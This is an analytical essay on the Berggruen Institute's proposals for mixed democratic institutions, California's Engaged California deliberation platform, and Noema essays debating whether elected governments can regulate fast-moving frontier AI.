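# The Berggruen Institute and Noema on Democracy's Speed and AI Governance

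## The argument of the two books: elections, long-term decisions and a mixed constitution

The Berggruen Institute is a nonpartisan think tank in Los Angeles that studies how governments make decisions and proposes changes. Nicolas Berggruen, an investor, and Nathan Gardels, an editor, founded it in 2010, according to Brookings (2019), the Washington research organisation that hosted a discussion of their second book. Berggruen funds the institute, and The Economist's *Democracy is Floundering* (2021), a reprint of a 2019 interview with the two founders, describes him as a billionaire who turned his wealth into a foundation. Before editing the journal New Perspectives Quarterly, Gardels advised California's governor on economic affairs for four years, according to the institute's profile of him.

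The Institute also publishes Noema, a magazine of essays, with Gardels as editor-in-chief and Berggruen as publisher. Other writers now dispute the two men's ideas in the magazine. Much of that dispute concerns whether elected governments can keep up with frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them). Behind it is the founders' older claim that elections reward short-term thinking and that democracies need other bodies alongside their elected ones to correct for it. In one of his *Weekend Roundup* columns for Noema, Gardels wrote of a "hybrid form of democracy". Hybrid governance is a convenient name for the mix he and Berggruen favour: elected bodies, expert or appointed bodies, and direct participation by citizens. They have set it out in two books, published seven years apart, and changed their minds between the first and the second about who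 should correct for short-term thinking.

### Consumer democracy and the Chinese comparison

Berggruen and Gardels (2012), in *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century*, start from the idea that Western countries have changed from industrial democracies into "consumer democracies". People in a consumer culture learn to expect immediate gratification, and they bring that expectation to elections. Candidates then have a strong incentive to offer services now and defer paying for them, and both households and states sink into debt. Frontline's *East, West and the middle path* (2013), an admiring review from India, highlights their phrase for this, a "Diet Coke culture" in which people want consumption without savings and government without taxes.

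Paralysis has a separate cause. *Political Meritocracy and Direct Democracy* (2014), a chapter on California's experience, recounts a conversation in which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried that American democracy had turned into a "vetocracy", where lobbies and rigid factions had grown strong enough to block anything that threatened them. Together, the two problems mean that debts grow while nobody has the power to deal with them.

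*Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century* rejects the usual reply that democracies at least correct their mistakes because voters can throw out a failing government. Its first chapter calls Western democracy "no more self-correcting than China's system" and compares it to the financial markets that had recently crashed. The preface to the German edition, *Klug regieren* (2013), gives the example of Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Agenda 2010 reforms, which loosened the labour market. Such measures take years to pay off, and voters removed Schröder before these did. Germany later had Europe's strongest economy, so the preface concludes that voters had misjudged the value of the reforms, much as bond markets mispriced Greek debt.

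I would expect a sceptic to read the same case the other way, and the facts allow it.

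## The argument of the two books: elections, long-term decisions and a mixed constitution

An elected government passed Agenda 2010. The reforms damaged the chancellor's career but remained in place after he left office, so they look like a long-term decision that survived an electoral system. The preface also assumes that the reforms caused Germany's later strength.

By contrast, Berggruen and Gardels admire China's long planning horizon, its unity of purpose and a personnel system that tests officials on their performance throughout their careers. They credit the country with lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty in three decades. Political meritocracy ordinarily means choosing officials by examination, record or expertise instead of by popular vote. *Klug regieren* uses "meritocracy" more broadly, for a nonpartisan governing body, permanent or temporary, that reconciles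 competing interests and makes decisions for the long term. Its Western example is the cabinet of technocrats under Mario Monti, whom Italy's president appointed in late 2011. Berggruen and Gardels write that the cabinet rested on popular sovereignty but that voters could not put pressure on it.

They call China an autocracy that lacks democratic accountability, transparency, independent courts and free expression, and they expect it to decay as earlier dynasties did unless it loosens control. They therefore advise China to "lighten up" and the United States to "tighten up". For China, this means more participation and more accountable officials. For the United States, it means a more "depoliticized" democracy, in which populist pressure and special interests cannot influence long-term decisions. McKinsey's *A middle way for governance*, a short version of the argument, adds that citizens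 should handle local matters within their competence and consent to delegate more complex ones upward.

### The 2012 template

The book's fifth chapter turns these principles into a model constitution, presented as a thought experiment for others to adapt. In a book review for the London School of Economics, Dennis Shen (2013) describes a legislature with an indirectly elected lower house, built as a pyramid, and an appointed upper house. Independent monitoring bodies, a free press and citizen participation check both houses.

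NeuFutur's review of *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century* (2015) adds that voters directly elect the "lower level" of the legislature. The most likely reading that fits both this and Shen's account is that citizens elect the bottom tier of the pyramid and each tier then chooses the one above. Civil servants would serve for no more than about ten years because, the book argues, longer careers lead to cronyism and capture by the interests an agency oversees. Citizens would also keep watch online, an unofficial role the book calls a "monitory webocracy". The book's example is Chinese microbloggers who embarrassed the government by exposing party excesses.

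In a pyramid, national politicians would not have to campaign before a mass electorate. That should make money and slogans less useful, but it would also put several layers between voters and the politicians responsible for a decision. Neither reviewer reports who appoints the upper house, who can dismiss its members or which house prevails when the two disagree, although these rules would determine how accountable the "accountable meritocracy" was.

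The proposed constitution varies between texts. According to NeuFutur, the 2012 book discusses merging California's two legislative chambers into one, with fewer constituents per member. *New Democracy*, an undated sketch on Nicolas Berggruen's website, describes a directly elected parliament and an appointed senate, each also including members chosen by lottery.

### What changed in 2019

By the time of the second book, Donald Trump had won the presidency and Britain had voted to leave the European Union. In *Renovating Democracy*, Gardels and Berggruen (2019) treat populism and Trump's victory as symptoms. They argue that organised interests had captured the mainstream parties, which failed people hurt by globalisation and technological change, and that social media let people express the resulting anger. Their answer starts from the paradox that the more people take part in politics, the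 more a society needs impartial institutions to establish facts and broker compromises.

They call their remedy "participation without populism". It would give citizens more voice through deliberative bodies, where participants receive information, hear opposing cases in structured discussion and may change their minds before making recommendations. They still discuss China, now as a "harsh mirror" for the West, but they say explicitly that they do not want democracies to turn authoritarian.

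Gardels and Berggruen use American history to make much of the argument they made with Chinese history in 2012. *America At 250 & Beyond*, their essay updating the book for the country's 250th anniversary, describes two earlier "turns" in self-government and proposes a third. The Founders had learned from the Greek historian Polybius that monarchy, aristocracy and democracy each decay when one rules alone, and they wanted a constitution in which each restrained the others. John Adams imagined a lower house that would be a portrait of the people and a small upper house, chosen by the lower one, that would review its work calmly.

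The Progressives of about 1890 to 1920 concluded that this system had come to protect the privileged. They gave voters referendums, the power to recall officials, and the ballot initiative, which lets citizens propose and pass laws themselves. They also handed administration to nonpartisan experts, such as city managers and utility commissions. The third turn would keep the Progressives' direct participation and restore the Founders' second look.

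The authors cite California as evidence that direct participation needs one. Gathering signatures for an initiative there typically costs $10 million to $20 million, they report, more than most citizens can afford. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $224 million on Proposition 22, a measure about whether their drivers counted as employees. The companies won, and the market value of the ride-hailing firms rose by $13 billion the next day. Californians have also voted to lock in spending while limiting the taxes that pay for it. In polls, most people said the public should set taxes and the budget directly, yet a majority did not know the state's largest expense or its largest source of revenue.

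*Renovating Democracy* includes a "fundamental redesign" of California's government. At a 2019 London debate, recorded in Chatham House's *Direct Democracy*, Gardels described how a mediating body takes a raw public demand, turns it into workable policy and hands it back, either to elected representatives or to voters in a confirming referendum.

The Berggruen Institute (2020) described the idea in more detail in a report on renewing democracy. Some members of a nonpartisan upper house would be chosen by sortition, a lottery designed to make a body resemble the population. The others would be appointed or indirectly elected for their experience and expertise. The house would give a "sober second reading" to citizens' initiatives and to bills from the lower house. It could negotiate changes with an initiative's sponsors and, if they could not agree, put a competing measure on the ballot. The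 proposal leaves open whether the house could block a lower-house bill or only delay it.

The same report recommends citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, deliberate on an issue and make recommendations. The anniversary essay calls the members of these assemblies "temporary meritocrats". The phrase shows how far the argument had moved since 2012, when it attributed good judgement mainly to people with a record of achievement. In the later essay's view, randomly chosen citizens can acquire good judgement on a particular question if they have evidence and time. The Institute has tried to apply both ideas in California, first through its Think Long Committee of prominent citizens and later through the online platform Engaged California.

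The second book also proposes universal basic capital, under which every citizen would own a share of the companies and technology that create wealth. The authors expect intelligent machines to separate wealth from wages, so they want to spread ownership from the start instead of relying only on taxing the winners later. In The Economist interview they suggested several routes: savings accounts invested in funds, public shares in companies that had benefited from state-funded research, and royalties for patients whose medical data led to new drugs. They have since returned to the idea in an essay that the Berggruen Institute lists with the phrase "Whose Time Has Come" in its title. In *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving*, Gardels links sharing AI-created wealth to citizen deliberation, arguing that societies last when both their economic and their political institutions include people.

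### One pension reform under three systems

To compare the designs, suppose a state's pension fund will run short in 25 years, and the cheapest fix is to raise workers' contributions now and raise the retirement age in stages.

In an ordinary legislature, the governor's party introduces the bill early in a four-year term. Workers notice lower take-home pay within months, while most of the benefit arrives about six elections later. Unions organise against the bill, the opposition promises to repeal it, and nervous members in close districts ask for more study. The legislature passes a token increase and the shortfall grows, even though everyone involved has acted sensibly given the incentives of the next election.

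Under the 2012 template, lower-house members are elected by the tier below them, and upper-house members are appointed. A mass campaign cannot punish either group directly, so the full reform has a better chance of passing. But if the reform is unfair to manual labourers, because many cannot work until the new retirement age, they can vote out their local representatives but must then wait for the change to reach the higher tiers.

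The later design would begin with a citizens' assembly, which would hear from actuaries, unions and taxpayers over several weekends and recommend a slower rise with an exemption for heavy work. The upper house would review the plan and negotiate with the sponsors of any rival initiative. The legislature or the voters would then decide, and could still reject the plan. They may still be tempted to put off the cost, so the design depends on deliberation having weakened that temptation.

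### Reviews and objections

The first book did well with reviewers. The Financial Times put it among its best books of 2012. Shen called it "a great read and important critique", but he complained that the authors say too little about how any country could get from its present institutions to the ones they propose. NeuFutur's reviewer had a similar doubt, because entrenched systems persist even when people dislike them. The endorsements on the publisher's page carry less weight because two of the endorsers, the economist Michael Spence and the former Singaporean foreign minister George Yeo, are also authorities the first chapter relies on. Fukuyama and the political scientist Yascha Mounk praised the second book. The Economist called it "a romp" through everything going wrong with politics, and thought a billionaire was an unlikely source for it.

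Some critics, including Andrew J. Nathan, a China scholar at Columbia University, doubt that meritocracy explains China's success at all. In ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model*, Nathan mainly criticises a book by the philosopher Daniel A. Bell, who directed a centre that Berggruen funded, but he also cites *Intelligent Governance*. He argues that promotion in China depends on personal ties, corruption and factional fights as well as on ability. China's leaders made good decisions when they freed the economy and bad ones on the environment, ethnic relations and human rights. He adds that rulers, like voters, can be irrational, and that rulers who silence criticism are less likely to discover their errors.

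Part of this criticism does not apply to Berggruen and Gardels, who list many of the same failings themselves. Their claim about cause is more open to criticism. In *Renovating Democracy* they write that China could take full advantage of open world trade "precisely because" of its consensus-driven, long-term political system, but they offer no comparison that would separate the effect of that system from the effect of market reform. At Chatham House an audience member, Oliver Grimshaw, asked why they had left out Asian democracies such as India, Indonesia and Korea. Gardels answered that half of India's people still had no toilets 70 years after independence, and that he was therefore "not sure what voting means". He did not discuss Korea, which is the harder case for his argument.

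Their better defence is that the West has to repair its institutions regardless of how China grew rich. That is reasonable, but it means the comparison with China adds little to their argument.

The other main objection is about accountability. At the same debate, Hans Kundnani, a Chatham House researcher, argued that Western governments had already moved too many decisions, especially economic ones, out of democratic contest and into independent agencies, and that more such bodies would deepen the resentment that feeds populism. He thought the proposed upper house sounded much like the House of Lords, and he wanted strong parties that openly represent different interests. Even Schröder, in his foreword to *Klug regieren*, warned that letting expert bodies decide, and not just advise, could raise constitutional problems in Germany. *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs* (Harrison,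 2024) reports a more general argument from Jonathan Bendor, a political economist at Stanford, that experts need to answer to people outside their field because they are themselves amateurs at most things.

Gardels replied that a citizens' assembly vetting a ballot measure is very different from a global trade tribunal. He said parties and interests would still compete, and only the platform on which they compete has to be impartial. When another questioner suggested that "mediating institutions" meant unelected people making decisions, Berggruen compared the institutions to juries that inform and advise, and Gardels said that the public or its representatives "always decide".

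That answers the objection for an advisory assembly. It is a much weaker answer for the appointed upper house proposed in 2012, or for Berggruen and Gardels's own definition of meritocracy as a body that takes decisions. Even the later upper house would have real power, because it could write the alternative that voters see on the ballot. Italy is also an awkward case for the argument. Monti's government was their model of depoliticised rule in 2013, but in 2019 Gardels cited Italy's Five Star Movement as a leading example of citizens demanding to make laws themselves.

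The Economist put a blunter version to them, suggesting that democracy may work well and merely produce results that "comfortable cosmopolitans" dislike. They answered that elections are only one part of democracy, and that the institutions in which people reason and compromise between elections have decayed. They added that if citizens had had a forum for deliberation before the Brexit referendum, "the outcome would have been different". Nobody can test that claim, and it raises the suspicion that they judge a process by whether it produces the result they wanted. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, which came up at Chatham House, supports their case better because it helped calm a bitter argument and left the final choice to voters.

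In an interview published by ScheerPost (2019), the journalist Robert Scheer asked Berggruen whether progress comes from enlightened people at the top or from complaints and demands from below. Berggruen said that he welcomed new ideas from anywhere and that they would often come from below. His answer was about where ideas come from, but someone still has to choose which questions a citizens' assembly will hear.

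## What the Institute has built and measured

Berggruen first tried out his ideas in California through the Think Long Committee for California, which he convened in 2010 and paid for. He chose its members himself from among politicians, executives and former officials of both parties, and voters could not remove them. They included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Condoleezza Rice, the former governor Gray Davis, the former state chief justice Ronald George, the economist Laura Tyson and Google's Eric Schmidt. The 2012 book argued for trusting people like these to think long-term.

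In November 2011 the committee published *A Blueprint to Renew California*. The plan would have extended the sales tax to services and cut income tax rates, to steady the state's revenue and raise about $10 billion more a year. It would also have created a permanent citizens' council, appointed by the governor and legislative leaders, that could put its own measures on the ballot. The committee gave up on taking the tax plan to voters in 2012, when Governor Jerry Brown was campaigning for his own tax increase, and the legislature never set up the council.

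Two narrower reforms that the committee supported became law in 2014. Voters approved a stronger budget reserve, and the legislature changed the initiative process. The public now has 30 days to comment on a proposed initiative before its sponsors collect signatures, and the sponsors can withdraw it late in the process if lawmakers offer them a deal. In 2018 a property developer withdrew a privacy initiative in exchange for a consumer privacy law, and soft-drink companies withdrew an anti-tax initiative in exchange for a ban on new local soda taxes. The reform created the bargaining that Gardels and Berggruen wanted, but only for people who could afford to collect the signatures.

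By 2020 the Institute had moved away from panels of eminent people. Its report that year recommended citizens' assemblies and an upper house chosen partly by lottery. California has created neither and has an online platform instead.

### How Engaged California works

According to Gardels in *Strengthening The Connective Tissue Of Democracy*, the Institute spent two years developing Engaged California with the governor's office and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Governor Gavin Newsom launched it in February 2025, and the state's Office of Data and Innovation runs it.

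Residents sign up and post comments about a problem, and these comments set the agenda. Staff and AI tools sort the comments into themes and possible policies. Participants then return to read background information, discuss the options and rank them. Finally, the responsible agencies publish a reply. At the launch, Gardels wrote that agencies "are obliged to respond in a timely manner" and that the aim was government action within two months.

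Whoever condenses a thousand comments into a short list of options has most of the discretion, because that list determines what participants can rank. In the first trial, a group of policy specialists, disaster-relief experts and community leaders did this with generative AI.

### The Los Angeles fires

That trial was meant to speak for Altadena and Pacific Palisades on recovery from the fires that destroyed much of both in January 2025. Residents commented and rated ten topics between March and 16 May, according to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*. The state's final account, Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, records 1,289 comments from this round, which the group turned into 19 options. In the second round, participants posted 1,504 comments and replies and cast 3,977 votes, an average of about 209 per option.

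Burying power lines had the highest average support, at 92%. Better water systems for firefighting had 87%, and stronger emergency communications had 86%. Dedicated teams for building permits and a catalogue of financial help each had 82%.

Gardels wrote that the process had reduced "thousands of comments" to 19 categories. That is too high, because the total reaches 2,793 only if it includes the second round, which took place after the 19 options existed. Jeffery Marino, who directs the state office, and Micah Weinberg, a Carnegie scholar who helped design the platform, came closer in a May 2026 op-ed in the Miami Herald, *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, which gave figures of more than 900 people and more than 1,300 comments. The comment figure is slightly above the state's own count. For people, the state reports only how many it invited, more than 3,000.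 By October 2026 the governor's office credited "thousands of local voices" with 19 recommendations, although the residents had chosen five priorities from 19 options.

Government actions that resulted from the vote are harder to find. Engaged California lists official actions under each priority, but some of them predate the vote. For power lines, it cites an executive order that Newsom signed in March 2025, when residents were only starting to comment. Other actions, such as filling water tanks and helping people through the permit process, are things most governments would do after a fire this large. Rent assistance is a better candidate, because the state writes that "we listened to renters" and points to a county fund that includes it, but the state offers no evidence that the county added the money in response. Marino and Weinberg say the plan is "visibly shaping decisions" and give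 buried utilities and faster permits as examples, but officials had begun work on both before residents voted.

What residents did get was a public answer to each of their priorities, which is more than a normal comment period provides.

The five priorities also required little sacrifice. Few people who have just lived through a fire would oppose more hydrants, and nobody had to decide which neighbourhood would wait or whose bills would rise. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) found the discussion civil and timely, and thought a short, text-only exchange made sense for displaced and traumatised people. But he considered such exchanges generally insufficient for difficult trade-offs, and wrote that the pilot had not yet reached a truly representative mix of residents. Limits on paying participants directly made that harder.

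### The deliberation on AI and work

Newsom opened the platform to the whole state on 7 May 2026. The announcement, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Governor of California, 2026), invited people to say how AI was affecting their work and the economy and what the state should do about it. A questionnaire came first, followed by live online discussions in small groups.

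Marino and Weinberg had promised discussions in June among "a random and representative set of people", but the questionnaire stayed open until 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Recruitment was also looser than they had described. The plan in the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* was to choose participants by lottery from people who had answered the questionnaire and said they were interested. Such a lottery produces a group that resembles the volunteers, so for true sortition the organisers would have had to correct for who volunteered.

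The state published the resulting report, "Humans in the loop", on 13 October. Over 2,700 Californians took part through the questionnaire and discussions, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*, in a state of about 39 million. Three themes drew the strongest support, as *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) describes:

- holding AI companies accountable for harm they cause
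- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
- setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely

Individual participants asked for openness about data centres, tests for bias before companies release a model, and a requirement that companies "open up their black box" and support more peer-reviewed research.

None of the three themes is mainly about jobs, the subject the state had asked about. Marino and Weinberg had said in their op-ed that a good deliberation would make people choose, for example, between protecting existing jobs and speeding up retraining, or between taxing the AI industry and protecting California's lead in it. The headline findings settle neither choice, but they do show that people who came to talk about work also wanted to talk about liability and data centres, which a survey with fixed answers might have missed.

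In a brief response, Newsom's office said the recommendations would help guide policy and add to a framework that already included SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, and SB 813, which sets up a way to certify independent organisations that verify AI systems. The office did not commit the state to adopting any particular recommendation.

The process took 159 days from launch to report, with 56 spent on the questionnaire and 103 on the discussions, analysis and writing. The state continued to make AI policy during that time. On 18 September Newsom ordered agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing tougher rules, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). By 1 October, about two weeks before the public's report on AI at work, he had signed laws limiting how employers can use AI to fire or monitor workers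 or to override their decisions, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

Officials could have read the questionnaire answers earlier, so the report's date does not prove that the public had no influence. But the legislature had finished for the year in August, and any new statute based on the report must wait for 2027 and a new governor. In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The September order probably influenced that work more than the deliberation did.

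### A permanent programme without a duty to answer

Engaged California will outlast Newsom's governorship because AB 2103, which he signed in September 2026, gives the programme a statutory basis from 1 January 2027. Until then it rests on administrative authority alone, and a new governor could end it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2103* (2026). The bill had no registered opposition.

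The bill text in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) is weaker than Gardels's description of the platform. Agencies must help with outreach and supply data, but they need not answer recommendations or adopt them. Each year the office must tell the legislature's budget committee which recommendations the state carried out and whether they helped with the problem. These reports could eventually provide the evidence missing from the Los Angeles case, although the office would be assessing its own programme.

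The leaders of the two legislative chambers and the state's secretary of government operations will choose the topics. Citizens cannot put one on the agenda. Outside funders may not help choose topics or take part, a rule that would apply to the Berggruen Institute if it became a funder. The office can run a deliberation only if the legislature or another state body funds it, or if the governor has declared an emergency.

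The law defines deliberation as structured dialogue on a set topic that leads to recommendations. It does not require participants to hear opposing cases, though hearing them is central to Gardels and Berggruen's idea of deliberation. Weinberg, in a message on democracy.community, welcomed the bill's lack of detail because it lets the designers keep improving the method. The lack of detail would also let a future administration run something close to a survey and call it deliberation.

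### Taiwan, Ostbelgien and other examples

In *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving*, Gardels acknowledges that most citizen deliberation is only advisory but argues that this is starting to change. He cites vTaiwan, the online platform on which California modelled its own. By his account, it has handled 26 national issues, and more than 80% of them led to government action. Both figures date from 2018 or earlier, so they don't cover later cases. "Action" could mean anything from a new law to a minor rule change. A government that brings an issue to a platform is often planning to act anyway, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the public changed the outcome.

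Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has a stronger institution. Each year the region invites 1,500 randomly chosen residents to join its citizens' assembly, and 30 take part. The regional parliament must consider how to carry out their proposals but need not adopt them. Gardels credits the assembly with a ban on mobile phones in middle schools and with public money to recruit young people into nursing. He calls these "binding policies", but they became binding only when parliament approved them. A standing council of former assembly members chooses the topics, so citizens there have control over the agenda that Californians lack.

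His other examples show how California could have gone further. Barcelona's platform lets residents submit their own proposals, and once a proposal has enough support, the city must accept, amend or reject it and give reasons. In *Government ‘With’ The People*, Gardels describes a Paris assembly of 100 residents, drawn by lot for a year, who worked with politicians and civil servants on a bill about homelessness and greener streets. The city council passed the bill. The drafting took extra time, but officials did not then have to spend months working out how to respond.

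### Carnegie's warnings about AI in deliberation

California needs AI in this process because its staff cannot read and compare everything that thousands of people write. In March, Weinberg warned in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (2026) that the same tools can obscure which views are authentically human. He went further in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), published in May, twelve days after the AI deliberation opened.

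He worries most about AI summaries of public comments. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them fear its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary may put their concern under a general heading such as "community impact", or leave it out. It may also present a split between people who want rural clinics and people who want urban hospitals as broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". With thousands of comments, neither the participants nor the organisers can easily spot such mistakes. Invented agreement is especially damaging because the process is meant to find common ground.

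Weinberg also points out that public bodies often lack the staff to check such tools, that they depend on private vendors, and that no international standard exists for AI in deliberation. He wants organisers to let participants correct AI summaries before officials see them. That would take more time, and he accepts that speed and reflection conflict. A government could use AI to turn 50,000 responses into a tidy report in 48 hours, but people would not have had time to understand each other's reasons.

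The state's own experience supports some of this. In a second exercise, 1,469 state employees left 2,477 comments over ten weeks about making government more efficient. The Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* explains that staff had planned to rank the most popular solutions, but the comments were too long and varied to count that way, so staff sorted them into 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead. The AI model applied all 65 labels to some comments that were hard to classify. Staff caught this because researchers had first labelled a sample by hand and kept checking the results, and staff labelled the last difficult cases themselves. Government Technology reported that the office has also released its raw data for outsiders to analyse. These precautions are sensible, but they are part of the reason AI does not make deliberation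 as fast as it might seem.

### The Governance Index

The Institute also tries to measure how well countries govern. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Hertie School in Berlin compile the Berggruen Governance Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on three things. Democratic accountability covers elections, checks on the executive, and the freedom of citizens and the press to hold officials to account. State capacity is the ability to raise money, coordinate and carry out policy. Public goods include health, education, infrastructure and a clean environment. The researchers combine existing indicators, many of them expert ratings. The 2024 edition covered 145 countries from 2000 to 2021.

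Established democracies such as the Nordic countries do well on all three measures. China has greatly improved its public goods with very little accountability, which fits the comparison in the 2012 book, but many other autocracies provide little of either. The scores do not show that democracies govern worse than autocracies, nor do they prove that democracy causes good government, since rich countries can afford better hospitals and most rich countries are democracies. The index is also a poor test of the founders' main complaint, because a government can score well on today's public goods while leaving the next government to pay for pensions.

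## Noema's debate: can elected governments keep up with AI?

Critics of elected government often conflate three complaints: legislatures act too slowly, elections make politicians short-sighted, and organised interests capture lawmakers. A slow legislature passes good laws late, and deadlines or more power for regulators would help. A short-sighted legislature puts off costs however fast it works, so it needs advice from people who don't face the next election. A captured legislature can act very quickly when an industry wants a favour, so speeding it up could make things worse.

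Gardels and Berggruen built their books mainly on short-sightedness, with some capture. Gardels's essays on AI take a different line.

### From disinterested scientists to the public

In 2024 the Berggruen Institute hosted Chinese and Western computer scientists in Venice for the third International Dialogue on AI Safety. Gardels printed their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In economics, a public good benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. The scientists applied the term to AI safety because a loss of control over AI in one country could harm every country.

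They wanted an international body to coordinate national safety authorities, and independent research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. They also wanted developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross agreed red lines, such as replicating autonomously or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. For the most capable models, states could require independent experts to approve this evidence before training continued.

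Gardels wrote that Big Tech's billions and the security rivalry between East and West had put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists who knew the technology from the inside had a chance of correcting that. This is close to the complaint about capture, but he was describing control of the technology rather than of Congress. He did not mention elections or slow legislatures, and his remedy depends on governments, since only states can compel audits or sign treaties. His precedent was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. Governments went on to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

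By 2026 Gardels was looking to the public instead, much as the second book had moved from eminent people to citizens chosen by lot. His essay *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* argues that AI companies turn the public's information into productive capacity, so the public must have a say in its use. He closes by quoting the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who says that "no government is moving fast enough", or has the will or standing, to organise such a say alone. He adds no evidence for this, and a lack of will is a different problem from a lack of speed.

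### What 131 years of upheaval would mean

Gardels relies on Macario Schettino, a Mexican writer on history, politics and economics, for his sense of how long the adjustment will take. In *The Rise & Fall Of Liberal Democracy's Shared Fiction*, Schettino argues that large societies depend on shared beliefs, and that new communications technology has repeatedly broken those beliefs since the 16th century. Printed pamphlets spread Martin Luther's protest in 1517, and Europe reached the Peace of Westphalia 131 years later. Newspapers helped bring down the old monarchies, and radio and film gave dictators a mass audience.

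Schettino writes that in each case the technology that caused the disorder later helped to end it. Printers moved from pamphlets to treatises and encyclopedias, and broadcasters moved from demagogues' speeches to the evening news. He expects AI to help end the disorder caused by social media, and hopes for a "hyper-democracy" in which people use a shared platform to learn about issues, discuss them and vote.

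Gardels takes this as grounds for patience and warns that the change "won't happen overnight". But the precedent offers little comfort, because by Schettino's own account about a third of Central Europe's population died in the Thirty Years' War before the settlement came. Europeans also had over a century to adjust to one machine, since the printing press worked much the same way in 1648 as in 1517, whereas AI companies can release several new models while a single bill is in committee.

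Schettino's history also understates the role of governments. Diplomats negotiated the Peace of Westphalia, and his list of what calmed the television age includes "regulated journalism". If regulation helped then, his pattern is a reason to start regulating early, and only a weak reason to trust that a fourth technology will settle down as three earlier ones did.

Schettino concedes that some group could control the platform that would run his hyper-democracy. Such control is the main concern of another Noema piece, Törnberg and Uitermark's *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic Tyranny*. It argues that platforms steer people through design instead of commands, and that a network that looks self-organising can still have an owner who adjusts its rules.

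### The case for friction

In October 2025 Noema published an argument against treating speed as the goal. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota describes modern democracy as a "paradigm of deference" in which citizens express a preference every few years and officials, regulators and experts decide everything in between. He thinks people who are used to deferring to specialists will readily defer to software. Officials with backlogs adopt an algorithm's recommendation as the default and then as the rule, and clerks who could overrule it forget how to do so.

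Sorota's example is the Netherlands, where the government used automated systems to police welfare benefits with little human involvement. This led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* specifies that these were childcare benefits and counts the case among Europe's most devastating algorithmic scandals. The Dutch state was fast enough, but the families needed a person with the authority to hear them and change the decision. Sorota writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", so better explanations from the software would not have been enough for him.

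He therefore defends friction as a "handrail" and accepts slower decisions and occasional gridlock as "the price of freedom". Sorota heads research at the office of Eric Schmidt, who sat on Berggruen's Think Long Committee. *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, by Schmidt and Sorota, makes a related case about Albania, whose prime minister had announced that an AI avatar called Diella would award government contracts worth over $1 billion a year. It argues that algorithms can improve efficiency but cannot choose between competing values.

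Like Gardels, Sorota supports assemblies. He praises Ireland's and wants AI to translate, summarise and help moderate so that more people can take part. But his argument counts against the 2012 book's proposal to move long-term decisions further from voters. The argument also covers only delays that protect people, such as a delay before a government cuts off someone's benefits. When Congress fails to agree on rules for frontier AI, the companies keep deciding for themselves, and the public has no more say than it would if an algorithm decided.

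### Who gains from urgency

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, distrusts the urgency itself. His December 2025 essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that AI executives warn of extinction to make themselves indispensable. By their logic, if catastrophe is near and a rival might cause it, "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness", and public deliberation looks like a luxury. Meanwhile, he says, governments write rules for hypothetical systems and neglect the warehouse workers, content moderators and asylum seekers whom AI already affects.

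Of these contributors, O'Sullivan comes closest to defending ordinary regulation. He wants developers to demonstrate safety before deployment, and he wants audits for bias, limits on surveillance, and citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as facial recognition. He sees these as political choices that voters can make without understanding the mathematics.

O'Sullivan's account of motives is stronger than his account of the technology. He treats human-level AI as a forecast that has slipped for decades and serves investors by staying just out of reach. AI's measured gains over the following year make that view hard to maintain. A warning can also be true even if the speaker benefits from it, and some of the scientists in Venice gave much the same warning without a frontier company to promote. They concluded, as O'Sullivan does, that developers should first have to prove safety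 to a public authority.

Events in October 2026 fit his suspicion of the companies better. Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the leading House bill and thought it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. This is evidence of a company trying to shape the law but not of capture, because the bills that members of Congress put forward in December were stronger.

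### Eighteen months, five doublings

The charge that elected governments are too slow looks most serious next to measurements of AI progress. To measure that progress, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

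Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House, would start 18 months after it became law, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can handle would double five times during that delay, a 32-fold increase. If the best model could handle an eight-hour task when the president signed the bill, its successor could handle a 256-hour task, more than six working weeks, when those measures began.

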